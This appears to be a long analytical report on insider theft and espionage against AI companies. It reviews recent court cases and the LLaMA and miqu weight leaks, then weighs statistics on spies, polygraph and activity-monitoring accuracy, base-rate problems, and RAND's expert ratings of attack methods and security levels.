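OpenAI fired Alfozan on 9 October, and he was arrested the same day. He had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October for himself, his wife and their newborn son. Prosecutors say the Saudi government originally paid for the wife's and son's tickets, and that after the airline cancelled the flight, a member of the Saudi military booked them on another to Qatar. Alfozan's lawyer replied that this man was the wife's brother-in-law, and that she had left because of a visa problem and planned to return. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors also cited frequent contact between Alfozan and an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family.

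These contacts would fit either a state operation or a well-connected Saudi family, and Alfozan isn't charged with working for anyone. He faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors have to prove that he deliberately used a device to record other people's conversations, or tried to, but not that he captured a trade secret or wanted to help Saudi Arabia. The charge avoids the problem that undid the espionage convictions in Ding's case, but a guilty verdict wouldn't establish who the recordings were for, which is the most important question.

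Officials' statements announcing the arrest went beyond the charge. The FBI's director said the aim was to capture conversations about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and the US attorney spoke of prosecuting people who try to steal American technology. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

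Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. In November the defence asked again for his release and said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that this wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The defence's statement is significant because investigators had already had about six weeks to look. But it is the defence's account of what prosecutors conceded, and it refers only to new evidence.

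Tse agreed to release Alfozan on 24 November, with an ankle monitor and a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to put up half of the bond and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Tse cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. The bail decision doesn't settle whether Alfozan planted the recorder.

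Prosecutors asked the court the next day to put Alfozan back in custody, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. A bond deters flight because the defendant and his friends lose money if he disappears, but it deters less if a government might repay them. KQED reports that Tse himself had called a Saudi offer of money "possibly limitless". Alfozan's lawyer said he had complied with every condition of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The court was due to hear the prosecutors' request on 3 December.

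OpenAI's staff had warned about its security in earlier years, but the company deserves some credit for finding the first recorder so quickly. Data-loss software would not have helped, because the conversations never passed through a company computer. Protection against this kind of theft depends on locked rooms, regular sweeps for devices, and people who question out-of-place objects, such as the toilet paper behind the television.

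### Xuechen Li and the move from xAI to OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, who had worked on its Grok models. According to the complaint, Li accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. On 25 July, three days before resigning, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system. xAI says it discovered this on 11 August while reviewing logs from its security software. It also says that at a meeting three days later, Li admitted in a handwritten statement to taking files and trying to hide it.

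A handwritten admission by Li would be strong evidence, but the public account of it comes from the company suing him. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Courts issue such orders to prevent harm during a case, and the orders don't establish that the defendant stole anything.

xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. Lin dismissed the first version of that suit in February 2026, with permission to file an amended one, because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. Her decision illustrates how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible. Even if a departing engineer did take files, their former company still has to connect the new one to the theft, and most of the evidence for that would be inside the new company.

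The share sale suggests that high pay doesn't always protect AI companies. Shares that an employee can't sell are a reason to stay loyal, since a scandal could make them worthless or lead the company to cancel them. Once the employee has sold the shares and accepted another job, that reason is gone, just when the temptation to take something useful is greatest. A company could watch file transfers more closely after a large share sale or a resignation, though in this case a resignation alert would have come three days too late to prevent the copying.

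### Photographed screens in the Google processor case

In February 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three engineers from San Jose, all Iranian nationals. Samaneh Ghandali and her sister Soroor had worked at Google, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, had worked at a chip company. The indictment accuses them of stealing trade secrets about processor security and cryptography, including some about the Tensor processor in Google's Pixel phones. The Tensor processor is different from the data-centre chips in Ding's case, so the charges concern an AI company's hardware rather than its AI research.

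Prosecutors say the defendants first moved hundreds of files to an outside messaging platform and to personal devices. Google's security systems detected suspicious activity by Samaneh Ghandali in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She then allegedly stated in a signed affidavit that she hadn't shared Google's confidential information outside the company. A few months later, Google accepted a similar statement from Ding.

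According to the indictment, the defendants also photographed screens. On the night before Samaneh Ghandali and her husband travelled to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his employer's trade secrets on his work computer screen. Prosecutors say a device linked to her opened the photographs in Iran. The charges are trade secret theft, conspiracy and obstruction of justice, so a conviction wouldn't require proof that the Iranian government received or benefited from anything.

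If the allegations are true, Google's monitoring worked, but the theft continued at another company, which may not have known about Google's suspicions. The later theft was done by photographing screens, which leaves no trace in a log of file transfers. Photographs of two dozen screens could easily capture the important parts of a chip's security design or a training recipe. Employers can keep phones out of the most sensitive rooms, but that doesn't help when staff take their work laptops home.

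### The leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for access and agreed to use them only for research. About a week later, someone posted a public link to download them on the forum 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Meta asked websites to remove the weights but could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Within days, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

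In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People who tested it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's best model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model and trace a leak but doesn't stop anyone from using the file.

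Meta had given copies of LLaMA to many outsiders whose computers and behaviour it couldn't control, and Mistral had given a copy of its model to a customer, so neither leak required a break-in or a dishonest employee at the developer. In each case, the main safeguard against further sharing was an agreement. The person who leaked LLaMA has never been publicly identified. Someone may have taken the file from an approved researcher, but it seems more likely that a recipient ignored the rules.

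The statement that no theft of model weights has been confirmed holds only if these leaks don't count as theft. In ordinary language, people who share a file they were allowed to have are breaking a promise, which isn't quite stealing. Trade secret law can treat such a disclosure as misappropriation, but only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and Meta's wide distribution would have made that harder to argue. Neither company sued anyone over the leaks.

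No developer has publicly confirmed the covert theft of a leading closed model's finished weights. The LLaMA and miqu leaks don't contradict this, because Meta was already sharing LLaMA with researchers and Mensch described miqu as an old model. Both leaks, like Manning's and Snowden's, became known only because the leakers intended the files to be published.

### What court records can show and what they miss

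Court records are the best public evidence of how insiders take material from technology companies. They contain dates, logs and camera footage, and a trial gives the defence a chance to challenge that evidence. Of the four court cases involving AI companies described here, only Ding's has reached a verdict. His theft convictions stand pending appeal, while the claims against Alfozan, Li and the three engineers remain allegations.

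The records also make it possible to compare how long employers took to notice. The comparison should include Levandowski, because Google's self-driving unit learned of his downloads from a supplier's misdirected email.

| Person | First known act | Employer noticed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski | December 2015 | December 2016 | A supplier's email, then a search of old logs |
| Ding | May 2022 | December 2023 | An alert about a later upload, then news of his investor pitch |
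| Samaneh Ghandali (alleged) | By August 2023 | August 2023 | Google's security systems |
| Li (alleged) | July 2025 | August 2025 | A review of security logs |
| Alfozan (alleged) | About 28 September 2026 | About 30 September 2026 | Staff found the recorder |

Court cases make companies look better at detecting theft than they are, because monitoring produces the evidence that makes a lawsuit or prosecution possible. An employee who leaves no trace in the logs is unlikely to become a defendant, however much they take. This bias exaggerates the companies' advantage over the governments that employed Fuchs, Khan, Manning and Snowden, where monitoring caught nobody. The delays before discovery are shorter in more recent cases, but this could also be misleading, since thefts from 2025 and 2026 that take years to discover can't be in the table yet.

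Even when a company discovers a theft, it may not tell anyone. A prosecution brings bad publicity, takes up senior engineers' time and risks revealing more about the secrets in court, so quietly dismissing the employee is often easier. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet, as in Hall's case. If an intelligence service recruited an AI researcher, the case might therefore stay secret because it was serious.

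The law also determines which thefts appear in court records. The cases often involve uploads and personal storage devices because copying a thousand files leaves evidence that a jury can understand, while explaining a training method from memory leaves almost none.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating which employees are most likely to steal, because there are few of them and investigators may look harder at people with ties to rival countries. Several of the defendants are Chinese, Iranian or Saudi nationals, which people already cite in arguments about foreign staff at AI companies, but many of the industry's engineers come from abroad. The cases also include Levandowski, who took his files to a competitor in the same state.

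## Statistics and tests: can vetting and monitoring catch insiders?

A handful of court cases can't show how insiders usually behave, so researchers have collected larger numbers of cases and counted how many spies volunteered, what they wanted and when they stole. These counts give employers some idea of where to look. Other researchers have tested the countermeasures, for example by adding simulated thieves to a real company's computer records. Their results are less encouraging, because a check that catches most spies will usually flag far more innocent people than spies.

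### Americans who spied

The Defense Department set up PERSEREC, a research centre on personnel security, in 1986 after learning that a Navy radioman had spied for 20 years. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), the fourth report in the centre's series on espionage, covers 209 American citizens. Courts had convicted most of them, and Herbig included the rest, such as people who defected or died before trial, only if there was clear evidence that they had spied. Coders took the data from press reports, books and other public sources, following a detailed codebook.

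| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Money was the main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Received no payment, where known | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Stopped before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

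Volunteers outnumbered recruits in every period. Friends and relatives recruited many of the others, so foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter of the most recent group. Training staff to recognise a suspicious approach from a stranger would not have helped against most of these people.

Money mattered more than the table suggests, because many people had several motives. It was a motive for 37 of the 67 most recent spies (55%) and the main motive for 25 of them. The 28% in Herbig's summary is money's share of all the motives recorded, rather than the share of spies who had it as a motive. The coders judged motives from public sources, without interviewing anyone, so small differences between the periods don't mean much.

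Nobody in the database who began after 1979 was motivated mainly by coercion. This may be less reassuring for an AI company than it sounds, because the database leaves out foreign nationals, who are often the most exposed to threats against relatives.

Half of the recent group were at least 40 when they started spying, so a background check on a new graduate could easily come 15 years too early. Surveillance made up 36% of the known methods by which investigators caught them, and tips another 22%. Surveillance usually starts after somebody becomes suspicious, so tips probably played a larger part than the figures show. Polygraph results appear only within a mixed "other" category, with items such as financial analysis and documents captured in Iraq.

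Herbig calls the decline in long spying careers "heartening". Some of it is probably real, but some must be an artifact of the database. A person who began spying in 2012 couldn't have reached five years by 2015. A spy who began in 1995 and was still undetected wouldn't be in the database, whereas the earliest group had decades longer to be discovered.

### Thefts shortly before leaving

PERSEREC mostly counts people who took government secrets. CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected cases closer to an AI company's situation. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analysed 48 cases that US prosecutors brought to court. In 56% of them, the insider stole at least some of the material within a month of resigning.

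Most of these people didn't have to get past any barrier. In 79% of cases they took material from their own area of work, and in 48% they had helped to create it. The researchers thought many felt entitled to it. In 44% of cases the thief had signed an agreement that the material belonged to the employer.

They divided the cases into 27 in which the insider acted mainly alone, usually to take something to a new job or their own business, and 21 in which the insider was part of a larger plan, often with a leader who recruited others. The larger plans gave employers more chances to notice. In about half of them, the main insider had access to only part of the target material and had to find a way to get the rest. All 12 cases meant to benefit a foreign government or company involved larger plans.

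A follow-up study, *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013), estimated how far back an employer should look when someone leaves. CERT had 93 cases of intellectual property theft by then, but only 26 fitted the question and had exact dates. The study fitted a curve to the time between each person's last theft and their departure. Under this curve, counting back from the last day of work, each day has a 2% chance of being the day of the last theft if no later day was. Sixty days of records would therefore include the last theft in about 70% of cases (1 − 0.98^60), and three weeks of records would include it in slightly more than 30%.

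The 70% figure is rough, since the curve fitted the data poorly and there were only 26 cases. It also describes only people who left before their employer discovered the theft, so it excludes spies who steal and stay, as a foreign handler would normally prefer. Even with the right logs, a reviewer may not recognise a theft. The researchers left the question of how to tell theft from ordinary work for later.

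Even so, reviewing a departing employee's last two months seems well worth the effort. Linwei Ding started copying files long before he resigned, but he was still moving some in his last month, and those could have led a reviewer to the rest. The review has to happen quickly, ideally before the person's last day, because afterwards the files may be abroad.

### Counting Chinese espionage

CSIS, a think tank in Washington, has listed 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. About 46% involved hacking. Among the cases where it could identify who was behind them and why, 54% were aimed at commercial technology and 29% at military technology. Chinese government or military employees were directly involved in 49%, private Chinese citizens in 41%, and non-Chinese people in 10%.

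Every incident counts equally in these percentages. An engineer who took one company's paint formulas counts as much as the hackers who stole data on nearly 79 million people from a health insurer. Some incidents also appear twice, including a theft of Space Shuttle data, described in the same words under April 2005 and April 2006, and an attack on 23 gas pipeline companies. CSIS admits that the list is "more anecdotal than we would like". The list leaves out smuggling cases and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of stealing intellectual property, many of which may well involve departing employees.

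CSIS regards hacking as China's preferred method, while Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, considers insiders the most damaging. Both could be right, since insiders may steal less often but take more valuable material. Incident counts can't show which method does the most damage, and nobody has measured the damage well enough to tell.

### Who is missing from the counts

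Like the espionage histories and court records, all of these collections leave out thefts that nobody noticed, which can badly distort the results. Suppose that 50 engineers steal by copying files and 50 by remembering what they know, and that employers catch 30 of the first group and one of the second. A researcher studying the 31 known thieves would conclude that 97% of thieves copy files, when the true share is half. The CERT figures on timing could have a similar problem. If companies check departing staff more carefully than other employees, they will find more thefts by departing staff, even if other employees steal just as often.

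The collections also have no comparison group of honest employees. Men made up 91% of the most recent spies in Herbig's collection, but they also held about four-fifths of the government and military jobs with access to secrets, so most of that 91% reflects men's share of those jobs rather than a greater inclination to spy. Moore and colleagues found signs of job dissatisfaction in 23% of the CERT cases, but this doesn't show that dissatisfaction is a warning sign, because it may be just as common among people who never steal anything.

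CSIS makes a similar mistake when it concludes that nationality predicts espionage and ethnicity doesn't. It chose the cases because China was behind them, so naturally many of the people involved were Chinese nationals. To find out whether nationality predicts espionage, a researcher would need to know how many Chinese nationals do similar work in America without spying. For the same reason, an AI company can't use any of these sources to estimate how many spies to expect among its staff.

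### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other physical responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner judges whether the person is lying. US agencies use it to screen employees and to investigate incidents. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence, with particular attention to the Energy Department's laboratories, including the nuclear weapons laboratories.

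The council worked through an example in which 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50. The examiners still have to decide how suspicious a result must be before someone fails.

| | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who pass |
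|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Strict threshold | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the sensitive threshold, 1,606 people fail, and only one in 200 is a spy. With the strict threshold, 41 people fail and about one in 20 is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The strict threshold classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time.

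Real polygraphs are probably worse than this. The median index in the laboratory data was 0.86, and the council thought that such studies overestimated accuracy. All 57 studies it used were about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, where the examiner can ask a clear question such as whether someone took a file home yesterday. Screening relies on vague questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised, and honest people may not be sure of the answer. Some evidence also suggests that truthful members of stigmatised groups can produce the responses that examiners expect from liars. A trained spy might beat the test too, since people can deliberately alter everything the machine measures.

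The council did think polygraph screening might deter some spies and lead others to confess. These benefits depend on people believing that the polygraph works. The council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than a fake one that the subject believes is real.

Trusting polygraphs is dangerous because managers may relax other precautions once someone has passed, as Snowden did. The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs weren't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. The Energy Department later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

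### Monitoring what people do on their computers

Monitoring software has an advantage over the polygraph because it records what people do instead of how nervous they are. The most realistic public tests come from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues studied records from about 5,500 employees of a large company. Software on each computer logged about 1,000 actions per person per day, including emails, file use, printing and web browsing.

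A separate team led by CERT wrote scenarios based on real insider cases, then added fake suspicious activity to the records of real employees whose normal work fit the scenarios. About 0.2% of the employees became simulated insiders. The people building the detectors learned which employees these were only after handing in their results.

The detectors compared each person's day with that person's other days, with colleagues' days, or with those of the whole company. They used over 100 features, such as the share of someone's file activity that involved removable drives. The highest accuracy index was 0.979, on the same scale as the polygraph's. The 50 most suspicious days on the best list included 65 times as many planted days as 50 days chosen at random would.

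That is much better than chance, but only about 0.08% of all days were planted. Multiplying that by 65 gives around 5%, or two or three of the 50 on the list. An analyst who checked them all would have found ordinary work on the other 47 or so.

These results covered two months. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues extended the work to eight months, with 27 planted cases based on 13 scenarios. The plots included logic bombs (hidden code meant to do damage later) and employees selling their login details. Five different methods came first in at least one month. Since a real company wouldn't know in advance which method to trust, the researchers combined many of them. The combination's monthly accuracy index ranged from 0.72 to 0.90. They describe it as within 5% of the best single detector. That is true on average, but in the first two months it was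 about 9% behind.

Even at 0.90, a tenth of the ordinary days ranked above the average planted day. In a company that size, with 20 working days a month, that is about 11,000 employee workdays each month. But some planted days ranked much higher, and if an insider needs a week to steal something, one day that stands out could be enough to catch them.

The false alarms in these trials are realistic because real employees doing their jobs caused them. The detection rates are less certain because the CERT team modeled the simulated thieves on insiders who had already been caught, and a cleverer thief might act differently.

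Companies rarely let outsiders use their employees' records, so many researchers rely on synthetic logs of invented employees, both honest and dishonest. This includes much of the recent work with language models, which can read messages as well as count them. *Chimera* (2025) uses language-model agents to simulate the staff of imaginary organisations. Existing detectors did worse on its logs than on an older synthetic set from CERT, which suggests that the older set was too easy. High scores on either set are weak evidence that a detector would work in a real office, because whoever builds the simulation decides how unusual honest employees' behaviour can be. Real researchers have legitimate reasons to run odd experiments at night and copy huge files.

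### Why most alarms are false

Polygraphs and monitoring software are both limited by the base rate, which is the share of spies in the group being tested. Suppose an AI company with 5,000 staff, five of them spies, uses a check that flags 90% of spies and only 1% of innocent people, which is far more accurate than any polygraph. It would flag four or five spies and about 50 innocent employees, so only about 8% of its flags would be right.

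The company doesn't know how many spies it has. If it has one, about 2% of the flags will be right, and if it has none, all of them will be wrong. The list of 50 names would look much the same either way.

Repeating the check makes things worse if every flag counts against someone. If each innocent employee had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each month, about 570 would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice the errors would be less evenly spread, with people who have unusual jobs or habits flagged repeatedly and most of their colleagues never flagged.

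A second check can help a lot, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table shows the results of retesting the flagged employees with a check that also catches 90% of spies.

| | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Second check flags 1% of the remaining innocent people | 4 | 0.5 | 89% |
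| Second check flags half of the remaining innocent people | 4 | 25 | 14% |

The last row shows the result when the same innocent behaviour triggers both checks. An engineer preparing a new model for release may work late, open unfamiliar folders and move a lot of data, so these three warning signs can all have one cause. Foreign travel, calls abroad and money sent to relatives are also normal for an employee whose parents live in another country, so adding up such signals would mostly flag immigrants. A transfer to an unapproved drive together with an undisclosed job offer is much stronger evidence, because there is no obvious innocent reason for the two to occur together.

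### What to do with a flag

An employer who dismissed everyone on the first list would lose about 50 innocent people to remove four or five spies. The National Research Council recommended that agencies, if they used the polygraph at all, should investigate further after a failed test and never act against an employee on that result alone. It pointed out that doctors who screen for rare diseases normally have a more accurate second test for patients who test positive. Agencies had no such test to follow the polygraph.

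A company can at least ask for an explanation and check it. Since more than nine in ten of the people it interviews will be innocent, the interview should not damage an innocent person's career. But a plausible answer isn't enough, since Snowden and Ding both had one ready. Checking the explanation against computer logs and other records is probably the closest an employer can get to the second test a doctor uses to confirm a positive result.

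This is manageable if the first check is good. At ten hours per case, 55 flags would take 550 hours, or a few months of one investigator's time. A test with the false alarm rate of the sensitive polygraph, 16%, would flag about 800 people in the same company and keep four investigators busy for a year. They would probably start to hurry, which would make them likely to accept a spy's explanation.

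Checking groups in which theft is more common also helps. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 employees leave in a year and 20 of them take files. The same check would flag 18 thieves and about five innocent people, so nearly 80% of the flags would be right. The 20 is a guess, but theft by departing staff is surely far more common than espionage. This is a good reason to review everyone who leaves a sensitive job. Reviewing everyone also means that managers don't have to decide who seems suspicious.

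### Limiting access instead of judging people

Some employees do harm without meaning to, and no test of loyalty would find them. For *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016), Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 flash drives around a large university campus. The drives held harmless files that alerted the researchers when opened on an internet-connected computer. The first alert came in less than six minutes. Time reports that people picked up 98% of the drives and opened a file on 45%. The researchers put the attack's success rate between those two figures, because they couldn't detect a person who plugged in a drive without opening anything.

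Changing a drive's appearance didn't make people more likely to use it. Of those who answered a survey, 68% said they had wanted to find the owner. If the drives had carried malicious software, these people would have let an attacker in while trying to help. Staff at an AI company have presumably had more security training than the average student, but with thousands of employees, even a low rate would be enough to give an attacker access. Software that blocks unapproved drives works equally well whether the user is helpful, careless or dishonest, and it doesn't require accusing anyone.

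Restricting access has the same advantage. If all 5,000 employees can open the weights, so can all five spies. If only 50 employees can, and the spies are scattered at random, there is about a 5% chance that the group includes a spy. The real chance is higher because spies will try to get into the group, but to do that they have to ask for a transfer, invent a reason or recruit someone, as the leaders in the CERT cases did. Each of these gives the company something specific to look into.

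Access limits do much less to stop people who steal what they work on, as nearly four in five did in the CERT cases. Restricted interfaces and two-person authorisation can protect weights, but they don't solve this problem for ideas, because a researcher can't improve a training method without knowing it.

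## Expert ratings of the threat and the security levels built on them

Very few of the known insider thefts happened at AI companies, so past cases can't show how well a bribe or a planted applicant would work against one. RAND asked experts instead. Its 2024 study of weights lists 38 "attack vectors", or methods of attack, and rates how feasible each is for attackers at each of the five levels of operational capacity. The sequel on algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, lists 44. Both studies describe five levels of security, each designed to stop attackers at the matching level of capacity.

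### How the experts gave their ratings

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six government information security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two experts on insider threats. RAND listed an attack method if it had found a real case, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented considered the method new but likely.

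The experts rated methods from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility). RAND showed them draft scores, collected comments and held workshops where they could debate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. The final scores are therefore RAND's judgement of where opinion centred rather than averages. RAND also overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when known cases proved it was feasible.

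A score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An operation counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. The estimate covers willingness as well as ability, so a method that an attacker could use but would consider too risky scores lower. RAND doesn't translate the scores into percentages, but even a small chance per attempt can add up. If one bribe in ten works, an attacker who approaches ten employees has about a 65% chance of succeeding with at least one, unless somebody reports the offer first.

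The panel for the 2026 study was smaller, with 20 people. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco, and the other ten took part in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts. Only three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence attacks and one in AI research. The experts judged how feasible each attack method was and how well the proposed defences would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared these two sets of judgements to find security levels that were too weak or too strict.

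These ratings are harder to check than the earlier ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say in one chapter that they converted yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale, and in another that the experts rated each method from 1 to 5. They also promise full scores in an appendix, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation and contains no scores, so readers have only the summary findings.

### Scores for bribery, break-ins and planted staff

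These are RAND's 2024 scores for the main human and physical methods of stealing weights.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion of staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (planted applicants) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
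| Direct physical access to systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Access to devices in other places | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting past locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover of the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Scores for bribery and extortion rise from 1 to 4 between OC2, a capable individual with $10,000, and OC3, which includes criminal syndicates and insiders. Part of the increase may come from how RAND defined the levels. Each score describes the most capable attacker at that level, and at OC3 this can be an employee who already has access. "Cooperation" also covers people who help as a favour or out of conviction, who may not need to be paid.

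Organisational leverage means putting pressure on the company instead of an employee. A seemingly harmless investor or funder builds up financial or legal influence, then uses it to demand access. This takes patience and money, which is presumably why RAND's experts considered it feasible only for states.

Planting portable devices is the only method in the table that scores above 1 for amateurs. Anyone can leave an infected flash drive in a car park, and RAND found that a USB cable whose hidden chip gives an attacker full control of a computer cost only $180.

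Some of RAND's low scores now look too low. Criminals paid Coinbase's support agents bribes of $200 per photograph, which an OC2 attacker could afford. RAND's score of 1 for candidate placement at OC3 implies that a criminal syndicate would struggle to get its own person hired. But North Korean workers got remote jobs at hundreds of companies using stolen identities and laptop farms, which a criminal group could probably afford without a state's backing. The score may still be right for jobs with access to weights, which are much harder to get.

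The scores for states are the least certain. Experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Their views of human and physical methods varied widely, while they largely agreed about ordinary hacking. Most of the real cases behind the list come from governments and other industries, so the experts had to guess how well the methods would work against AI companies. They did agree that insiders were a significant risk and that companies should put a lot of effort into reducing it.

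RAND thought its assessments might underestimate the threat. Attackers may have methods that no expert on the panel knew about, and a state that has already trained its officers and built its tools can run another operation cheaply. RAND also mostly assumed that the attacker would be a foreign state stealing in secret. A company would have a much harder time if its own government were willing to use state power against it.

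### What "highly feasible at every level" means

In their summary, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the experts rated human intelligence threats and other non-cyber risks as "highly feasible across all adversary capability levels". This seems to contradict the 2024 table, where bribery, extortion and candidate placement all score 1 for the two weakest levels.

One reason for the difference is that insights can leak in conversation. An amateur with $1,000 can't bribe a senior researcher but can talk to one over a drink at a conference. The more detailed findings also list former employees, social engineering (tricking staff into helping an attacker), exposed passwords and badly configured systems among the methods that even an amateur could use, but not bribery, extortion, seduction or candidate placement. The finding is therefore good evidence that careless and departing staff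 are a risk whoever the attacker is, but poor evidence that amateurs can plant agents.

### Methods that matter more for insights

Of the 44 methods in the list by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 14 had no entry of their own in the 2024 study and so have no published score from either study. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six of the 14 as new but count the other eight, including seduction and the removal of storage devices, among the 38 methods inherited from the 2024 study.

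Seduction could work well against AI researchers because they form a small community and often meet at the same events. A long relationship also gives a spy continuing access, while a bribe may buy only one delivery. Former employees, like the targets of elicitation, may give secrets away without realising it.

Spies have long planted listening devices inside buildings. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden Great Seal of the United States. The listening device inside it needed no battery because the Soviets powered it by radio from outside, and American intelligence didn't find it until 1952. In 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers reportedly bugged East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil and gas. In both cases, the spies needed to get a device into the room only once.

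A spy could also listen from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a handheld directional microphone with a range of 150 metres, and an experiment in which MIT researchers recovered speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a crisp packet, vibrating in the sound. Skilled researchers carried out the video experiment as a demonstration, and a spy would probably find it easier to plant a recorder.

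Looking at other people's screens needs no equipment. In 2016, testers in 46 companies across eight countries tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A visitor, contractor or colleague from another team could do the same at an AI company, although ordinary companies may be more careless than AI laboratories, and the success rate doesn't measure how valuable the information was.

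Someone who steals a storage device may not want the data on it. A civilian contractor for the US Navy stole almost $600,000 worth of computer equipment, including hard drives, and resold it. Any secrets on a stolen drive could reach its buyer, which is a good reason to encrypt drives and keep count of them.

### What each level requires

Each level includes the ones below it, and the levels for insights also assume that the company protects its weights suitably. RAND defines levels 1 to 4 as systems that will likely stop all or most of the matching attackers. It defines level 5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

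RAND normally placed a measure at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method the measure was meant to stop. Measures against planted applicants and hostile investors therefore belong at level 4.

Level 1 is ordinary computer security, such as strong passwords, access logs and basic training. The only staff measure specifically for protecting insights is a confidentiality agreement. This is surprisingly little if former employees and careless staff are a risk even with the weakest attackers. A proper departure procedure would be cheap, but it appears only at level 2.

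At level 2, the company keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, posts guards at the data centres and logs every visitor. To protect research insights, managers share sensitive research only with people who need it. Departing staff lose their access promptly, return their devices and confirm they have deleted any company data from personal accounts. Staff also get a safe way to report colleagues' behaviour. RAND warned that level 2 for weights isn't designed to stop insiders, even though they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

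Level 3 is the first level designed with insiders in mind. The company gives fewer people access to the weights, makes them use interfaces that are hard to copy from, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive access. It also runs an insider-threat programme, searches the premises for unauthorised devices, and hires outside experts to test whether an insider could steal the weights.

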